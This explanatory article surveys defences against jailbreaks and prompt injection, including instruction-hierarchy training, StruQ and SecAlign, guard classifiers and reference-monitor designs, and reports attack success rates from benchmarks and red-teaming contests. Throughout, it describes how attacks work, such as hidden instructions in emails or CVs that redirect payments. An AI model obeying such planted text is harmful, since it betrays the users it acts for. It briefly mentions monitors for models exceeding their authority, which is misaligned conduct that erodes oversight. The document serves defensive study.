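# Where to place safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection: in the model, around it, or in the runtime and operating system

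## The two attacks and the places where a safeguard can sit

Large language models are programs that take in text and generate more of it. Companies have built them into chat services, search engines, email clients and coding tools, and have trained them to refuse some requests and to serve the person using them. Attackers can write text that defeats either kind of training. Security researchers sort these attacks into jailbreaks and prompt injections. The people who build AI systems disagree about whether to put the defence in the model's own training, in a second model that checks the first, or in ordinary software that limits what the first can do.

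### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who gives a model an input that gets it to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. One common method is to set up a fictional scene in which the model has no restrictions. The harm is in the answer itself, so an attack meant to get a recipe for a dangerous chemical succeeds as soon as the user sees the recipe.

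A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, which usually makes the user the victim. The text can arrive in the user's own message, which is a direct injection, or in content the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, which is an indirect injection.

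A user can carry out a direct injection without knowing it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) mentions a web page that slips extra text into whatever a visitor copies from it, so that the visitor pastes the attack into a chatbot. The same paper introduced indirect injection. It showed, on Microsoft's Bing Chat among other systems, that an attacker with no access to the victim's session could steer the model by planting text where the model was likely to retrieve it.

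The consequences of an attack depend on what the model can do. An agent is a model that runs in a loop and can call tools, so it can act on files, accounts or networks. OpenAI says a prompt injection could make a browser agent forward a sensitive email, send money, or edit or delete files. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) calls harmful text from a chatbot a content failure and a harmful action by an agent an authorization failure.

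That division is a good guide, but it has exceptions on both sides. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's tool that scores CVs and a candidate whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. The attack is an indirect injection, but the harm is a wrong judgement rather than a forbidden action. A user can also ask an agent to commit fraud, in which case the user is the attacker and the harm is a series of actions. The AgentHarm benchmark consists of openly malicious tasks of this kind, according to *StepGuard* (2026).

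Usage of the terms varies. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, independently proposed the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 and has since credited a tweet from that May, the earliest known use. In March 2024, Willison (2024) complained that people said "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. By his test, which *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* quotes, an attack is not prompt injection unless an application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Two widely used catalogues of AI threats, from OWASP and MITRE, nonetheless list jailbreaking under prompt injection. Pillar Security, a vendor in this market, concedes that product pages advertising "prompt injection protection" often leave unclear which attack they mean. The distinction matters to buyers because some controls that work well against one attack do almost nothing against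 the other.

### One turn of an agent

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice. The assistant can read her email and make payments from her bank account. Her inbox contains the invoice and an email from a stranger. The stranger's email includes instructions, in text she cannot see, for any AI assistant to send money to a different account.

The software that carries out her request consists of the model and the agent runtime, the ordinary program around the model that assembles its input and runs its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the plumber's invoice would pass through them in much the same way.

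The runtime first assembles a prompt. In Codex this includes a system message, definitions of the available tools, general instructions, a note on file permissions and network access, and finally the user's request. Each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority). The server converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that represent pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens from them. The output is either a reply, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to carry out an action.

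For the invoice, the first tool call would probably be an inbox search. The runtime performs the search, appends the results to the prompt and queries the model again. If the search returned the stranger's email, that email is now in the same prompt as the user's request. The model then calls the payment tool with an amount and an account number. The runtime sends the payment, appends the bank's confirmation and queries the model a last time. The model then outputs a message saying that it has paid the bill.

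Each new prompt in Codex contains the entire previous prompt, and the history carries over into later turns, so an injected instruction can influence every later step, at least until the runtime condenses the conversation. The model also does not contact the bank directly. It emits a request, and other software decides whether to act on it, so a safeguard can check the request first. But the assistant cannot protect the user by ignoring her email, because it needs the amount and the plumber's account number from there.

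### The places for a safeguard

A developer can intervene at eight points along this path. The last column of the table distinguishes in-band from out-of-band defences. An in-band defence relies on a model's reading of text the attacker can write, while an out-of-band defence controls what may happen without relying on that reading.

| Place | What a safeguard does there | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to disregard instructions found in outside content | In-band |
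| System prompt | Reminds the model of its rules and marks where outside content begins and ends | In-band |
| Input classifier | Reads incoming messages or documents and blocks or cleans suspicious ones | In-band |
| Output classifier | Reads the model's answer before the user receives it | In-band |
| Planner | Settles the steps of the task from the user's request, before the agent opens any outside content | Out-of-band, if outside content cannot change the plan |
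| Tool-call gateway | Checks each proposed action before the runtime carries it out | Out-of-band with fixed rules, in-band with a guard model |
| Operating system and network | Confine the agent to certain files, programs and addresses | Out-of-band |
| Human approval | Asks the user to confirm a consequential action | Relies on a person's judgement |

In practice, these places overlap. Spotlighting, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) classes under prompt construction, rewrites outside content so it no longer looks like an authoritative instruction. DataFilter also rewrites content, but at the input boundary, where it uses the user's request to decide what to remove.

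A guard model is a separate model or classifier that judges inputs, outputs or proposed actions. It can sit in several of the places, and its position determines what it has to judge. In the tests for *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect injections, the guard checked each piece of outside content before the agent received it, and the software replaced anything flagged with a fixed placeholder. *StepGuard* puts its guard just before tool execution. In the invoice example, the first guard would have to recognise the stranger's email as an attack, while the second would have to detect that a payment to an unfamiliar account does not fit the task.

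Large developers put safeguards in more than one place. Google says it protects its Gemini models with adversarial training, content classifiers, reminders in the prompt, removal of suspicious links and user confirmations. Its Chrome browser agent combines deterministic defences, which always produce the same result for the same request, with probabilistic ones.

### One stream of tokens

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases, and the comparison helps show why the newer problem has lasted. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. Many web applications used to build queries by pasting a visitor's input into a string of SQL. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could close the field meant for a name and add their own command, which the database would run.

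Parameterised queries solved this. The application gives the database a query with a placeholder in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database can treat that input only as a value. Narisetty and colleagues point out that this works because SQL has a grammar that a parser can use to tell code from data.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, hoped for the same remedy, an interface with separate parameters for instructions and data. In April 2023 he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the architectures then in use. One OpenAI model of the time already accepted separate "instruction" and "input" fields, but attacks in the input field still worked.

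The separate fields failed because they existed only outside the model. A language model has no parser that sorts its input into commands and values. It receives the system message, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence, and predicts what comes next from all of it. As David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". Role labels do influence the model, but only through a learned tendency, which other text can trigger by imitating a privileged role. Willison has reported on research into "role confusion", in which models inferred a passage's role partly from its style. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like text from a privileged role, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have read both versions as meaning the same thing.

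Even a clean separation between instructions and data would solve only part of the problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and several other institutions, raises two difficulties. Agents often need to follow instructions that they find in data, for instance when they learn to use a service from its documentation, so forbidding this entirely would severely limit them. An attacker can also corrupt the data without giving any instruction, for instance by forging an invoice with the wrong account number.

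### Borrowing from operating systems

If nobody can guarantee how a model will interpret a text, one option is to treat the model the way an operating system treats a program of unknown quality. The program can run and request things, but a separate component decides what it gets. This component, called a reference monitor, checks every protected action against a policy before the action takes effect. The policy is the set of explicit rules on permitted actions and data flows. Reference monitors date from the 1970s, and Narisetty and colleagues restate the three requirements that the computer scientist James Anderson set for them.

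- **Always invoked.** No route to a protected resource may bypass the check. This is easy to get wrong in an agent with many tools. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, applies only to Codex's own shell tool, the one that runs commands on the user's computer. Tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.
- **Tamper-proof.** Neither the agent nor the attacker may be able to alter the monitor or its rules. A policy file in a folder that the agent can edit would fail this requirement.
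- **Small enough to verify.** Reviewers must be able to examine the whole component and establish that it does its job. A few hundred lines of code can meet this standard. A second language model cannot, because there is no exact specification of its behaviour to check it against.

The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security guarantee to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends a design in which this base includes the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor, but not the model. The guarantee should then still hold if the developer changes the model or an attacker takes complete control of it. A developer who relies on training alone puts the model in the trusted computing base.

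Least privilege, the other principle that recurs in this debate, means giving a component only the permissions its task needs. An assistant paying a bill, for example, does not need permission to forward mail. The same paper explains that this principle is harder to apply to agents than to phone apps. An Android app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions in advance. An agent's purpose changes with each request, and a person or program must translate that request from ordinary language into permissions. Rules about single actions also do not control where information goes after the agent has read it. Engineers address this with information-flow control, which labels data by source and secrecy and restricts where labelled data may go.

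### Two meanings of "prevent manipulation"

Preventing manipulation can mean stopping the model from being persuaded or stopping the persuasion from having an effect. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) sets out both aims and compares an agent to a clerk who handles refunds. The employer trains the clerk to spot dishonest customers but expects some to get through, so the payment system caps refunds whatever the customer says. OpenAI applies the same thinking to software by looking for a source, which is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attack needs both, so a defender who cannot close the source can still guard the sink.

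Others assume that persuasion will sometimes work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-authors, whose argument the Berkman Klein Center (2026) summarises, break an attack into seven steps, starting with the injection. They assume the injection will happen and concentrate on interrupting the later steps. A paper on design patterns, which Willison quotes, goes further and proposes agents in which untrusted input, once read, cannot trigger any consequential action.

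This second kind of prevention suits injections much better than jailbreaks. A gateway that blocks payments to unknown accounts works even when an injected email has led the model to attempt one. But a harmful answer reaches the user by the same route as a harmless one, and telling them apart requires interpreting the content. Defense against jailbreaks therefore depends mostly on training and classifiers, however good the runtime and operating system are.

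### Measuring a defence

Researchers usually report two numbers for a defence. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence on. Either number is misleading without the other. For example, an assistant that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero but cannot pay bills.

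The benchmark behind many of these numbers is AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments (an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank) and wrote 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals for them. They then paired every task with every goal in the same environment:

40 × 6 (workspace) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629 security cases.

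One of the bank tasks is to pay a bill, and one of the attacker's goals there is to send as much money as possible to their own account, much like the situation with the plumber. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

In each case the attack text sits in a place that an outsider could realistically control, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code then checks the environment's state to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report utility without an attack, utility under attack (the agent must complete the user's task with no harmful side effects), and the targeted attack success rate, which counts only cases where the attacker's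 specific goal was met.

That last figure needs care because a low rate can reflect a model's incompetence as well as its resistance. In the 2024 tests, the more capable models tended to be easier to attack. The authors suggest this is because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even after falling for the injection.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Static attacks are fixed before anyone tests the defence, while adaptive attacks are designed or optimised against that defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack and little else, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could keep adding new ones. Many researchers have instead run it with the attacks it came with. Narisetty and colleagues object that the field has repeatedly read the results as evidence of resistance to attackers, when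 they only show resistance to a known list of attacks.

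## The view that the model itself should be trained to resist

In the plumber example, both emails contain payment instructions, but only the plumber's are genuine. Telling them apart requires knowing what the user asked for, who sent each email and what an ordinary invoice looks like. The main argument for building the defence into the model is that it processes all of this information together.

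The argument is stronger for open-ended work, because agents often need to follow instructions in the material they read, such as an installation guide. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) gives the example of a web link that tells the reader to click for a sports score, which the model should obey because doing so serves the user's request. A developer who relies on fixed rules has to decide in advance which of these instructions are acceptable, whereas a trained model can apply what it has learned to tasks the developer never considered.

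The same training can also help against jailbreaks, which rules on tool calls mostly cannot stop. Wallace and colleagues describe it as complementary to outside safeguards, such as asking the user to approve an action.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that jailbreaks and injections both work because models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed an instruction hierarchy, with the developer's system message at the top, the user's message below it and tool outputs such as web pages at the bottom. A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it serves the higher ones, and "misaligned" if it conflicts with them or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

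The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on synthetic examples of aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the system message. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen them. To produce indirect injections, the researchers trained a second model to plant instructions in search results, using reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward). They rewarded this model for confusing the target model, then trained the target model to give its original answer despite the planted text.

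Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, even though the researchers had deliberately left them out of the training data. However, the model more often refused harmless requests written to look like attacks, and the researchers expected it to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

This first version also gave up part of the case for training. It treated every instruction found while browsing as misaligned, so a model that had learned the lesson perfectly would ignore the installation guide. OpenAI's later rule is more permissive. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define it by starting with all possible responses and working down the ranks (system, developer, user, tool). At each rank the model keeps only the responses that satisfy that rank's instructions, unless none would be left, in which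 case it ignores those instructions:

B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if that set is not empty, and B_(i−1) otherwise.

Here C_i is the set of responses acceptable at rank i, and B_i is the set that remains after rank i is applied. The rule resolves conflicts, but some attacks, such as a forged invoice, don't create a conflict. Read literally, the rule would also allow an unrelated extra request, such as forwarding an email after paying the bill, unless a higher rank had forbidden it. The 2024 definition excluded such requests by counting them as misaligned.

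Guo and colleagues train the hierarchy in a loop:

1. They prepare tasks in which a high-priority message sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short Python program checks whether a response obeys it.
2. An attacker model writes a lower-priority message intended to break the rule. It tries the message on the current version of the model in training, sees the result and revises, within a fixed budget.
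3. The model in training answers the final message several times, and the program scores each answer.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

The tasks are deliberately easy, so a failure reflects a mishandled conflict rather than a hard task. Some contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model loses its reward if it refuses them. When the researchers removed these tasks, the model's average helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

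The method raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, which supports the claim that one kind of training can defend against both attacks. The model did slightly worse in ordinary use, with its win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model falling from 0.71 to 0.66.

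The harder test used 127 paid people who could refine their attacks. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Adding a second model to check the trained model's output lowered the rate to 7.1%. The success rates per attempt were 1.5%, 0.4% and 0.2%, so much of the attackers' success came from repeated attempts.

OpenAI has since scaled up the attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking agent that trains against a varied population of defenders while they train against it. OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, with computing power comparable to some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs.

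All of this depends on the runtime giving each piece of text the right role. A trained model gives privileged text more influence, so correct labelling is itself a security requirement, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out.

### Separate channels and preference pairs

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to extend the separation of instructions and data into the model. Their system puts an ordinary program in front of a specially trained model.

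The front-end program receives the developer's prompt and the outside data separately. It joins them with delimiters made from tokens reserved for that purpose, and deletes any copies of those delimiters from the data. It repeats the deletion until none remain, because removing one copy can create another. An attacker therefore cannot insert an exact delimiter, although a near copy may still get through.

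The delimiters mean nothing to a model until it learns to respect them. Chen and colleagues took a standard set of training examples and left half of them clean. To the data in a quarter, they added an instruction from another example. In the last quarter, they added a fake answer followed by a new instruction, to suggest that the first task was finished. The correct output was always the answer to the instruction in the prompt channel. (Examples with no data portion stayed clean, because they had nowhere to put an attack.)

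On two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, handwritten attacks then succeeded at most 2% of the time, with little or no loss of general quality. Attacks optimised by computer against the model succeeded much more often. The strongest method, which uses the model's gradients to search for effective text, still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

*StruQ* trains the model to give the right answer but doesn't directly train it to avoid the wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argue in *SecAlign* that this explains the remaining weakness. A language model can produce an enormous number of outputs, so making one more likely has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants.

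*SecAlign* therefore trains on pairs of answers. Suppose one example asks for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime, and another asks whether dinosaurs exist. The researchers append the dinosaur question to the first example's data. The desired answer is the Python function, and the undesired answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Both answers already exist in the original dataset, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The training then minimises this quantity:

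L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

Here x is the input with the injection, y_w is the desired answer and y_l is the undesired one. The term π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability in a frozen copy from before the training. Each fraction measures how far training has moved the model towards or away from an answer. The constant β, set to 0.1, scales those movements, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the desired answer gains probability relative to the undesired one, with the original model as the baseline.

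At the start both fractions equal 1, so the difference is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the undesired answer becomes e^20 times less likely (a factor of nearly 500 million) while the desired one stays the same, the loss drops to about 0.13. Changes of that size are normal because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*SecAlign* cut the success rate of the strongest optimised attacks to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and 8% on Llama3-8B-Instruct, compared with 27% and 45% for *StruQ*. Without either defence, the attacks succeeded 89% and 97% of the time, even though both models had already been through their makers' commercial tuning. So ordinary safety tuning does not seem to protect a model from injections, although hierarchy training helps with jailbreaks.

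These tests were narrow, since in most of them the attacker only wanted the model to begin its answer with a particular word, and no agent was acting on anyone's behalf. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) later broke both defences with attacks adapted to the models' architecture. Researchers are still extending the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), for example, extends it to five ranks of instruction.

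### What the developers report

Developers publish robustness figures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests at release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which gives an attack success rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The previous model, Opus 4.8, scored 0.5% and 5.5% on the same benchmark. According to TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, the benchmark has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Anthropic developed it with the security company Gray Swan and two government institutes, and adopted it after Claude models had nearly reached the top score on an older benchmark.

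In a separate test of browser agents, The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 itself and updated the model's card in August 2026. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, failed on about 0.05% of direct attack attempts and 3.77% of indirect ones. The other two versions, Terra and Luna, failed on 3.32% and 2.94% of indirect attempts. GPT-Red, which generated the direct attacks, had also helped train the model, so the 0.05% rate may not hold against a different attacker.

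Anthropic's benchmark gives some reason for that doubt. Within 15 attempts, 20.0% of attacks succeeded against Sol, hardly better than the 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Meta's Muse Spark did best among models from companies other than Anthropic, at 16.5%. Anthropic helped design the test and its own models came out on top, which is a reason to be cautious about the ranking but not to dismiss it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, received new robustness training and resists jailbreaks significantly better than Sol, but it does not make the same claim about injections.

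The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had attack success rates as high as 92% on an earlier outside benchmark by Gray Swan.

The setting and the other safeguards can change a result as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported two tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed, even without extra safeguards. On a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and within 200 attempts the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat gives a single-attempt success rate in coding of 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards. The newer model seems less resistant to attacks in coding, probably because the test was different, so figures from separate system cards do not form a trend.

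### A public competition

The largest public comparison avoids some of these problems because every model faced the same crowd of attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen.

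An attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email got the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary. The organisers asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results mostly measure the models' own resistance. They also disabled extended reasoning on most of the models.

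Some attacks succeeded against every model. They succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5% of attempts. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The other eight models had rates between those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5. Attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios counted in the final results, but against Opus 4.5 in only 13.

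Results from Dziemian and colleagues support the case for training. Across all 13 models, they found no significant link between capability and resistance, and concluded that the model family and its training recipe mattered more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, for example, have similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often against one as against the other. Newer models can also be more resistant. When the researchers re-ran 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest.

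In the same re-run, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues take this shared weakness as evidence that developers also need defences outside the model.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

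1 − (1−p)^k.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful historical case because its attack success rates are available for three numbers of attempts. The Decoder reported that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The table compares these and the later Claude results with the rates we would expect if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Prediction if independent | Reported |
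|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The reported rate is lower every time, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. Suppose 63% of the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 test could be broken, each with a 7.5% chance per attempt, and the other 37% could not. The overall rates would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported. Three rates are too few to prove that the scenarios divided this way, but they suggest that retrying works well on vulnerable scenarios and poorly on the rest.

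The simple formula overstates what a persistent attacker gains, but an average can hide tasks on which the model fails quite reliably. The attackers in the public competition also didn't appear to run out of ideas, since successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts.

### Whether a low rate is enough

Critics accept that attack success rates have fallen, but object that a rate describes a model against particular attackers, who can improve while the model stays the same. GPT-Red reliably broke OpenAI's earlier models up to GPT-5.5. The rate for a single model also depends on who is attacking. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of all attempts in the public contest, 2.5% of cases when the organisers re-ran successful attacks, and 4.7% of cases with the strong attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark.

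Even low attack success rates matter at scale. Dziemian and colleagues note that a deployed agent may process thousands of outside documents a day. If 1,000 of them contained attacks and each had a 0.2% chance of working, two would succeed on average. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% rate as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

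Proponents reply that few security measures come with a guarantee, and that the acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on how much harm each one does. A rate that is a nuisance when attacks spoil newsletter summaries would be a disaster if they emptied bank accounts. Real attackers also usually know less than testers. In the public competition, the testers could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Someone who plants text on a web page may never learn which agents read it or how they responded.

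That last point helps less with jailbreaks, because the user sees every answer and can immediately try again. For injections, the reply is reasonable when the possible loss is small, but training does not limit the loss. If the assistant that pays the plumber can also empty the account, a 0.2% rate is hard to accept. A payment limit would help, but the bank or the runtime would have to enforce it.

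## The view that a separate checker should watch the model

An operating system can't tell instructions for making a nerve agent from harmless text, so blocking a harmful answer requires a component that interprets the text. A developer who doesn't want to rely entirely on the model that wrote the answer can add a guard model, which is the main control against jailbreaks available outside the model.

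Supporters also point to practical advantages. A developer can update a guard when a new attack appears without retraining the main model and risking changes to its behaviour on unrelated tasks. A guard can specialise in one subject, such as chemical weapons, because it doesn't have to be good at anything else. Its mistakes may differ from the main model's, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together.

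A guard is still an in-band defence, however, and attackers can target it directly.

### What each kind of guard sees

| Guard | What it sees | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | The user's message or an outside document, before the model runs | One pass over the input, but blocking a prompt saves the cost of answering it | Prompts whose harm only becomes clear in the answer |
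| Output classifier | The answer, often token by token | A pass over everything the model writes | Answers that look harmless without the question |
| Exchange classifier | The question and the growing answer together | The same, with a classifier large enough to follow both | Harm spread over separate conversations |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the main model as it works | Almost nothing | Whatever those numbers don't reveal |
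| Action judge | A proposed tool call, usually with the task behind it | Extra computation for each action, and a delay if the action has to wait | Harmful actions that look normal for the task |

Guards that run before the model have the least information to work with. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) tested LlamaGuard 2, an openly available guard, on jailbreak prompts that an automated attack had produced against a 70-billion-parameter model. Given only the prompts, the guard detected 71.6% of them. A guard that waits for the answer has more context, but the developer pays for the whole answer even if the guard blocks it.

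Cai and colleagues propose a compromise in which very small models quickly draft answers to the prompt, and the guard reads the prompt and the drafts before the main model starts. This can work because a jailbreak written for a large model often affects a small one too. Compared with checking prompts alone, the method reduced missed jailbreaks by 32.4% on average, but the benefit was very uneven, with a standard deviation about as large as the average. Every guard in the comparison misjudged about 2% of harmless prompts.

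The guards that need the least computation reuse work that the main model has already done. As a language model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many. But a probe fits only one model, so a developer who replaces the model has to train a new probe. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use activations to detect cyber abuse.

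Judging actions is different from judging content. If an injection has redirected the plumber's payment, the assistant's reply that it has paid the bill looks harmless. A classifier for dangerous content would pass that reply, but a checker that examined the payment itself might catch the problem. OpenAI runs a monitor of this general type whenever outside customers use GPT-6 Astra with tools. It checks the model's reasoning and actions in real time and can intervene in severe cases, which the company says takes significant computing power. The monitor is mainly meant to catch the model exceeding its authority on its own initiative, but an agent redirected by an injection may behave similarly.

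### Turning written rules into a classifier

Anthropic has published unusually detailed tests of its guards against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of limited use to them.

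The starting point was a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The harmless list includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The harmless list matters because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block all chemistry.

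A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers in every category. The researchers used another model to remove accidental refusals. They made more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and had a model generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They added harmless text from outside contractors and trained two classifiers on the combined data, one for inputs and one for outputs. A developer can cover a new danger by editing the lists and generating new data.

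The output classifier gives a new score after every token, so the software can stop an answer partway. Its training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ_t BCE(y, p_t)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the predicted probability of harm after the first t tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers added with weight λ to discourage overfitting.

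In use, a single high score ends the answer, and the system can't take back text the user has already seen. The researchers therefore gradually changed p_t during training from the score at the current token to the highest score so far. Starting with the highest score would have made training unstable, because only one token in each answer would have contributed to learning.

### The first red-teaming campaign

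Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and estimates that 183 actively took part. They spent about 4,700 hours on it (90% confidence interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400). It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model scored each answer against a checklist based on what an unguarded model had written. An answer counted if it got at least half of the unguarded model's average score.

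None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. Sharma and colleagues believe many of the higher scores overstated the danger, because long answers full of loosely related detail could satisfy the checklist without being very useful.

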